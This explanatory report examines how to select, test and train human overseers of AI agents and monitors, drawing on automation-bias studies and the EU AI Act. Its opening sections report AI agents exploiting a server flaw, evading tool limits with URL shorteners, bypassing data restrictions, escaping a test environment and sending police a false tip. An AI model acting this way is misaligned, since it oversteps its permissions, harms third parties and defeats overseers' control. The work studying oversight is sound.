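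Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have committed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. The White House published the commitments, which are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so an auditor who starts in December may have to work without them at first.

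Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) shows what overseers need to catch. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. But *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) describes one in which a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and nobody noticed for two months.

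### How the work compares with the experiments

The table gives a rough comparison of the four tasks on features that affected deference in other professions.

| Task | Time for a decision | Feedback | Evidence available | Could a person do it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent's action | Seconds or minutes | Quick if something visibly breaks | The action, but not always its effects | Often |
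| Reviewing records | Hours or days | Rare | Plentiful, but too long to read | Only for a small sample |
| Judging test results | Days or weeks | Rare | Partial, since a model may behave differently outside the test | Sometimes |
| Auditing a company | Months | May take years | Whatever the company provides | Partly |

Approving an agent's action is the oversight task most like the experiments with pilots and radiologists, in which people judged one recommendation at a time. Auditing is more like lending, where feedback is slow and incomplete.

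The evidence an overseer needs may also be harder to recognize. In Skitka's flight task, any student who checked the gauges could see when an instruction was wrong. A request to a URL shortening service looks ordinary unless the overseer knows that the agent's tool has limits and that the service gets around them. Without that knowledge, a former pilot might check the request carefully and still see nothing wrong.

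Serious errors are also much rarer in frontier AI use than in the experiments. In the mammogram study, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, whereas Anthropic found four serious incidents in a search of 481 million transcripts. An overseer may go months without seeing one, so the error rates from the experiments can't be used to predict how often she would miss one.

Some of what agents do is beyond any overseer's knowledge. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Senior doctors may have judged advice better because they knew more about eardrums, but that advantage would disappear for work that neither a novice nor an expert could have done.

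### Which findings could transfer

People who approve AI agents' actions could plausibly fail to check them, as the pilots failed to check the false fire alert. In both cases the system is usually right, the decision is quick, and the evidence that the system is wrong is elsewhere on the screen. Some overseers might also remember checks they never made, as some pilots did.

In the diversion experiment, pilots checked less when the planning program displayed a reassuring estimate. An AI agent that describes its own work as complete and safe could have the same effect on the people overseeing it.

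The findings on pay and blame are also likely to apply, because they depend on incentives more than on the technology. An auditor who wants the company she audits to rehire her next year has a reason to be lenient, as does a loan officer who earns a bonus for each approval.

Knowing the task should help overseers. Security engineers are more likely than accountants to recognize an attempt to break out of a test environment, and accountants may be better at noticing gaps in a company's records.

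Human overseers at Anthropic have sometimes rejected correct machine judgments. The company trains its models on simulated tasks, called training environments, and uses automated monitors to flag environments that malfunction or let a model cheat. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

This could be algorithm aversion, but Anthropic doesn't report how many flags the reviewers were right to dismiss. The reviewers may have been too reluctant to accept flags in general, or poor at telling good flags from bad ones. They may also have been overworked, since Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Hiring people from a more trusting profession would help only if the problem was general reluctance.

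### The case for recruiting by profession

Some professions teach people to check things that are usually fine, as pilots do when they follow written procedures. That habit could help an overseer who has approved 500 harmless actions in a row. The simulator studies show that pilots don't always check, but an employer would still be hiring people who are used to checking.

Pilots and air defense crews also prepare for disasters that most of them will never face. Someone who has studied how a trusted system killed people may find it easier to believe that this could happen again. However, the evidence on how danger changes people is mixed. Combat may make soldiers bolder, which would be a drawback for an employer looking for caution.

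Employers can also read a person's profession on a résumé in seconds, whereas a good test of judgment takes time to build. A license may matter too, because a person who could lose it has a reason to refuse an improper request from a manager.

The strongest argument for choosing overseers by profession is that some professions have relevant knowledge. An employer has good reason to prefer security engineers for reviewing hacking tests, for example. But this argument only supports matching overseers to the material they review, not preferring pilots for their caution or avoiding traders for their boldness.

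### The case against

Caution learned in one job may not carry over to another, since the pilots in De Morais's study were cautious about flying but not about an abstract problem. An agent's request to run a command on a server is unlike anything in a pilot's training.

Comparisons between professions also mix several causes. An employer who hired West Point cadets for their supposed resistance to machines might be hiring people who are good at recognizing aircraft.

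Even a real difference between professions might be too small to be useful. Suppose that people in one profession are more reluctant to follow advice than people in another, and that their average following thresholds differ by 0.3 standard deviations. Nobody appears to have measured such a gap on the same task, but this is similar to the difference in risk tolerance between German financial advisers and lay people. If both professions follow bell curves of equal width, the share of the two curves that overlaps is:

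$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.3}{2}\right) \approx 0.88$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The chance that a random member of the more reluctant profession has a higher threshold than a random member of the other is:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.58$$

An employer who chose between two candidates by profession would pick the more reluctant one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The table shows how much larger the difference would have to be for profession to be a good guide.

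| Difference between averages (standard deviations) | Overlap | Chance of picking the more reluctant person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 86% |

The more reluctant person may not even be the better overseer, because a high threshold is no sign of good discrimination.

### Testing candidates on sample cases

Employers could instead test candidates on examples of the work. An employer could show them 40 records of agents' actions, each with a monitor's recommendation to approve or block, and make half the recommendations wrong. The records could come from real incidents. Anthropic has published one of its incident transcripts, but an employer would also need unpublished ones because candidates may have read the famous cases.

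Testing people can be much more useful than knowing their profession. Suppose an employer wants someone with a high threshold and tests ten people from the less reluctant profession. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If r is the correlation between test scores and behavior at work, hiring the top scorer gains 1.54r standard deviations on average, while hiring an untested member of the more reluctant profession gains 0.3. Even a weak correlation, anything above about 0.2, therefore makes testing the better choice.

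A test of 40 cases measures a threshold quite well but discrimination less well. Suppose candidates follow about 70% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, and their true scores on both measures have a standard deviation of 0.5. Test scores would then correlate with true scores at about 0.92 for the threshold and 0.77 for discrimination. Even if the correlation with discrimination in real work were only half of that 0.77, choosing the highest scorer of ten candidates would improve discrimination by about 0.6 standard deviations.

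At 15 minutes a case, the test would take ten hours, which is a lot to ask of an applicant but not much compared with a year's employment. A greater weakness is that candidates know they are being tested and encounter errors constantly. Someone who checks every case for ten hours may stop checking after three months with few errors. Neither a short test nor a candidate's former profession can rule this out.

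An employer can use profession to decide whom to invite and the test to decide whom to hire. It should still invite some people from other backgrounds so that it can check its assumptions about professions.

### Whether mixed teams catch more

A company can use reviewers from more than one profession. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%.

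Reviewers are unlikely to miss errors independently, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all errors involve code and half involve money. A security engineer catches 90% of the code errors and 30% of the money errors, and an accountant does the reverse. Each catches 60% overall.

| Pair | Code errors caught | Money errors caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
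| Two engineers | 99% | 51% | 75% |
| One engineer and one accountant | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The mixed pair does better than the two engineers because its members know different things, so each catches errors the other is likely to miss. Two people with the same knowledge but different risk tolerance would tend to miss the same errors, although the more cautious one might block more of the actions that both found doubtful.

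It is still unclear whether mixing professions in practice reduces the number of errors that all reviewers miss. Skitka's pairs of students did not do significantly better than students working alone, but the two members of each pair had similar backgrounds. Mixing professions can't help if both reviewers read the same misleading summary, or if the second assumes the first has already checked.

The search for Claude's break-ins hints that a different approach can matter. Anthropic's first scan used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed some. Staff came across these later while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. They were looking at the same records for another purpose, and nothing suggests that they came from another profession.

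Reviewers can also differ in whom they work for. In 2025, an internal team and an outside group, METR, both reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would carry out sabotage. An outside reviewer may not notice much that an employee would miss, but has less reason to keep quiet about any problems.

### Who decides how bad each mistake is

Adding a second reviewer usually increases false alarms as well. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Each reviewer independently blocks 60% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones.

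| Rule | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 6 | 999 |
| Either of two reviewers can block | 8.4 | 1,898 |
| Both must agree to block | 3.6 | 100 |

If either reviewer can block an action, the second one stops 2.4 more harmful actions but causes 899 more needless interruptions, or about 375 for each harmful action stopped. Leaving aside the second reviewer's pay, that is worthwhile if a harmful action is more than about 375 times as bad as a needless interruption. The company can't sensibly choose between these rules until it has decided roughly how bad each mistake is.

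If an organization doesn't decide how much worse a leak of customer data is than a needless delay, its reviewers will decide for themselves. Suppose one reviewer treats a leak as 99 times as bad, while her colleague treats it as 9 times as bad. By the same reasoning as for the radiologist's biopsies, she should block any action with more than a 1% chance of causing a leak, and he should block only those with more than a 10% chance. Whether an action with a 5% chance goes ahead will then depend on who is on duty.

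If the company openly set how much weight each kind of error carries, much of this variation would disappear without either person being replaced. An outside auditor could also examine those weights, whereas no one can audit a reviewer's temperament. A company that weighted a data leak only twice as heavily as a delay, for example, would have to defend that figure.

Written estimates of the harm from each kind of error have limits. Few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance, so reviewers with the same instructions may still disagree. The harm also differs between actions, and a company under pressure to release a product may choose figures that favor speed. For some actions, such as sending a tip to the police during a test, a flat prohibition would be simpler. Pilots seem to treat some hazards this way, but a company doesn't need to hire pilots to adopt the rule.

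The company also has to judge its reviewers by the weights it has published for different errors. If it says that leaks are 99 times as bad as delays but criticizes only the people who cause delays, reviewers will focus on avoiding delays. New incentives can also have mixed effects, as they may have had at the Chinese lender that began holding its loan officers responsible for defaults.

### What European law requires

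The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Under Article 14, providers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what they can and cannot do, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 names this bias but does not mention the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice.

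Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people support. The Act does not specify a profession or a level of risk tolerance, so a bank could appoint a former pilot or a former loan officer if that person was competent to oversee the system.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Separate confirmation helps keep the second person from copying the first, though the same blurry image may still mislead both.

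The EU postponed these oversight duties through an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. Providers and deployers already have a more general duty to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

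The oversight duties depend on how an organization uses a system, so they will cover only some oversight of frontier AI. A company that uses a frontier model to screen job applicants will have to appoint competent overseers. A developer that runs agents in its own security tests generally won't have to under these articles, so it decides who is competent to oversee that work, although the Act places other duties on developers of the most capable models.

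## How to train overseers and arrange their work

Every overseer has to learn which of a machine's recommendations to reject. A general warning that the machine makes mistakes does not teach this. It may only raise the overseer's threshold for accepting advice, so that she rejects more good recommendations as well as more bad ones.

Suppose a monitor recommends whether to approve or block each of 100 actions by an AI agent, and is right in 80 cases. The table shows a hypothetical overseer before training and after two kinds of training.

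| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 78 |
| After a warning to be skeptical | 52 | 28 | 7 | 13 | 65 |
| After practice at finding errors | 72 | 8 | 7 | 13 | 85 |

The warning and the practice both halve the amount of wrong advice she follows. The practice also improves her ability to tell right advice from wrong, raising d′ from 0.76 to 1.67, while the warning barely changes it (0.77). With the warning, she rejects 20 more right recommendations to avoid 7 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does at least about three times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

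### Letting trainees see the machine fail

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied engineering students who supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. A decision aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check its diagnoses by opening readings from the tanks and valves. The researchers told the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

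In the first experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of 42 students followed. Of 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Most students could therefore have caught the error, but the warning did not ensure that they did.

The second experiment, with 88 students, tested whether seeing a failure would help. Half saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

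| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Only 11 students made the error, so the benefit is uncertain. A difference this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time, according to an exact test.

The experiment also shows how automation bias develops as people use an aid. Students' trust rose while the aid worked and fell sharply after a single failure. Those who had seen an early failure regained much of their trust over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking, opening 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. Because they checked more even as their trust recovered, the early failure probably made them better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, not just more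 suspicious. However, the researchers counted errors only on the final wrong diagnosis, so they could not tell whether these students also rejected more right ones.

People can learn a narrow lesson from a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a similar simulation with 23 students. During training, about half saw the aid miss two faults, while the rest heard only that it might fail. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 18% of the first group overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the second. The next time, the two groups overlooked the fault at about the same rate, presumably because the second group had now seen a failure too.

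But 74% of the students later followed a wrong diagnosis, and the two groups did so about equally often. An earlier experiment by the same team found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. Overseers therefore need to see a monitor both miss a harmful action and misjudge one.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The later experiment suggests that training can reduce it, even if some people still make errors. Skitka's students also followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about the bias, but an order to verify had little effect.

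### Checking without noticing

More checking does not always help. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. In the second, 5 of the 11 who followed it had done the same. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been, four of these five could not answer correctly. Three remembered the gas flow as normal when it had been far too low.

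An employer therefore can't assume that an overseer understood a file just because a log shows that she opened it. The employer could require her to enter details from the file, such as the website an agent contacted or the amount it tried to spend, before she can approve the action. The experiments did not test this remedy, but it would at least expose inattentive checks.

Simpler checks may also help. The students completed 98% of the necessary steps for the easiest faults but 91% for the hardest. Students whose aid also carried out the repairs were especially likely to skip steps on hard faults.

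### Feedback on each decision

Feedback can teach an overseer when a machine is wrong, but it may only change how much she trusts the machine. Participants in Srinivasan and Thomason's study learned the correct answer after every decision, but they could not tell from one case whether the AI was right about the next. Their threshold for following its advice still shifted with their trust in it.

A record of past disagreements, sorted by type, would be more useful. Suppose an overseer and her monitor have disagreed about 50 actions, and the employer has since found out which was right each time.

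| Type of action | Monitor right | Overseer right |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | 27 | 3 |
| Payments | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 32 | 18 |

If she had always deferred to the monitor, as the total suggests she should, she would have been right 32 times. If she had deferred on network access and trusted herself on payments, she would have been right 42 times. The record shows her when to follow the monitor, whereas the total would only lower her threshold for deferring.

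### Planting known errors in routine work

Overseers can get feedback only when someone knows the right answer, and for much of what AI agents do, nobody will know it for months. An employer can give feedback sooner by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong, then blocking the action if the overseer approves one.

Planted errors would also let overseers see mistakes more often. If one recommendation in 10,000 is wrong and an overseer reviews 200 a day, she will see a real error about once every 50 working days. One planted error a day would give her regular practice and a reason to keep checking.

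Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, used planted errors to identify people who rely on AI too much. Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to aliens by solving logic puzzles against the clock. Using two well-chosen planted errors, the researchers could predict with over 90% accuracy whether a participant was in the more or less overreliant half of the group, compared with 50% for guessing. They used the planted errors to measure overreliance, so the study does not show that such errors make people more vigilant.

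Dividing overseers into halves by error rate is easier than measuring each person's exact rate. If an overseer misses 6 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. The employer should also plant correct recommendations that look odd, because otherwise an overseer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Overseers may recognize planted errors, particularly if the employer copies them from famous incidents or writes them all in the same style. An overseer might then catch 90% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones. To detect this, the employer can have auditors look for errors in her ordinary work, then compare the share she had caught with her score on the planted ones.

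### Judging before seeing the advice

An overseer can also record her own judgment before she sees the machine's. This lets the employer separate her skill at the task from her skill at using advice. It may also lead her to defer less, since physicians in the research that Columbia DBMI described deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first.

But making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is weak protection against deferring too much. Hedman's participants did this and still gave up more than half of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. Committing to an answer first might even make it harder for people who reject too much advice to change their minds.

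Recording a first judgment also takes time. At 20 seconds each, recording them for 300 actions a day would take an extra 100 minutes. An employer could ask for first judgments on a random tenth of actions instead, which would take 10 minutes and still produce a useful record.

### When the AI declines to advise

Some changes to a decision aid affect confident people and unconfident people differently. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, 455 online participants made eight decisions. The researchers told some of them that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and the AI then withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. The researchers measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

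| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among everyone else could be due to chance. Having the AI sometimes decline to advise seems to have kept the self-rated experts willing to accept its advice. When their first answers were wrong, their acceptance fell from 57% early in the session to 41% later if the AI always advised, although that fall could also be due to chance. If the AI sometimes declined, their acceptance rose from 61% to 67%.

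The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. The self-rated experts found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes declined. But the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of a 15-point increase, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

These people might also have accepted more bad advice if the AI had given any. If experienced overseers ignore a good monitor, their employer might still try having it give advice less often. The employer would have to make clear that silence means the monitor has made no judgment, because an overseer who took silence as approval could make more omission errors.

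### Explanations that persuade without informing

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were overpriced. They had advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, some a written explanation, and some both. The published rates imply the following values of d′ and c.

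| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68% | 56% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 62% |
| Separate assessments added | 72% | 64% | 0.24 | −0.47 | 63% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 60% | 0.33 | −0.42 | 64% |
| Both added | 77% | 65% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 67% |

Participants who saw more information followed more of the AI's advice but were hardly better at telling whether it was right. Following more advice improved their decisions because they had been rejecting too much good advice. Every group still did worse than the 75% they would have achieved by always copying the AI. With an AI that was usually wrong, the same explanations could have made their decisions worse.

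The separate assessments mattered mainly when they agreed with each other. Participants seem to have taken agreement as evidence that the AI was right, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its assessments agreed or not. Agreement may be a better sign of accuracy in real systems, but an overseer needs to know whether it is before she relies on it.

Explanations may also reduce the advantage of knowing the job. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers judged tutoring with help from an AI. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 76% of the online workers'. When it also gave its reasoning in text, the two groups did not differ significantly. The explanations of targeting intelligence discussed earlier likewise made Israeli personnel more accepting of the intelligence,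 but this is not evidence that their judgment improved.

Srinivasan and Thomason reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% by adjusting explanations to people's trust. The AI assistant gave reasons for its recommendation when a participant's trust was low, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong when trust was high. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance, but they did not help people who trusted the AI too little.

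The assistant's measure of trust came from ratings that participants gave after every decision. The researchers could not predict trust accurately from behavior alone. An employer would therefore have to keep asking for ratings, and some overseers might give whatever answer made the work go faster.

Alternatively, the aid could describe the situation without recommending an action. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Wrong information harmed the pilots' decisions more when the aid also recommended what to do. But in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students followed the wrong diagnosis about as often when the aid only diagnosed the fault as when it also planned the repair, though each group had only 14 people.

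### Teaching people about the system they use

In a 2024 report on automation bias for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for how well users must understand a system before they use it. Their example is Tesla, which recalled two million cars in December 2023 and changed their driver-assistance software remotely. Drivers could read a summary of the changes but did not have to pass a test on them.

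Boeing failed to adequately explain new flight-control software to pilots of its 737 Max. Pilots did not respond to the software's errors as Boeing had assumed they would, and two crashes killed 346 people. Kahn and colleagues therefore recommend that designers keep systems consistent and explain any changes to existing users.

The regular policy reviews that Kahn and colleagues also recommend should cover training. Critics faulted the US Army for training Patriot missile crews with rote drills instead of practice in judgment. In the Navy, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do it manually even when their system could do it automatically. Neither approach prevented deadly mistakes, but the comparison shows that an organization can unintentionally teach its staff to defer to machines.

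For frontier AI, an overseer's qualification would have to expire when the model changes. An overseer who learned the old model's weaknesses might distrust the new one where it has improved and miss its new errors. Testing her on recent errors from the new model would show whether her training is out of date.

### Whether training should depend on background

Overseers who follow too much machine advice need practice at catching errors, while those who follow too little need evidence of where the machine does better than they do, such as the record of disagreements about network access. A vivid lesson about AI failures might therefore help a trusting novice but could make a skeptical expert reject even more good advice.

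The case for matching training in this way is inferred, because the closest experiments tailored the AI's assistance to people, not the training they received. Swaroop and colleagues used two planted errors to classify participants by how much they overrelied on the AI, then gave the more overreliant people different help, such as hiding the AI's recommendation when the AI was uncertain. These people became more accurate, while the less overreliant did about equally well with every kind of help. Harvard's engineering school describes related research in which software learned what kind of help to give. In many cases, people with this help did better than either people or the AI alone.

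Even if matching works, profession is probably the wrong basis for it, for the same reasons it is a poor basis for hiring. Personality is not a reliable basis either. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people's overreliance stayed stable during a session, but personality questionnaires did not conclusively predict it. A test on sample cases, like the one for job candidates, would be a better guide.

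To test matched training, researchers could measure which overseers defer to the machine too much and which defer too little, then randomly assign people in each group to either practice catching the machine's errors or see evidence of its strengths. If matching matters, the practice should help the first group more, and the evidence should help the second group more.

### How long training lasts and what it cannot teach

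Training may wear off. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students kept checking throughout a two-hour session after seeing one failure. The researchers note that at work such habits develop over months and years, so the result does not show how often an overseer would need a refresher. An employer could find out by tracking how many planted errors each person catches over time.

Training also can't replace knowledge of the work. The students in the space capsule simulation had learned to diagnose every fault themselves, so seeing the aid fail reminded them to use a skill they already had. An overseer who cannot tell secure code from insecure code will not find a flaw by looking at the code longer. Seeing many examples of failure may just make her more reluctant to approve anything.

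When an overseer cannot check an agent's code, her employer can sometimes change the work so that she can. It could require the agent to make changes in small steps, or run each change in an isolated copy of the system where she can see the effects. It could also send the code to a specialist. If nobody available can check an action, the employer should decide in advance whether to allow such actions, based on the system's record and the harm a mistake could do. Asking an overseer to approve the action anyway would make her responsible for a judgment she cannot make.
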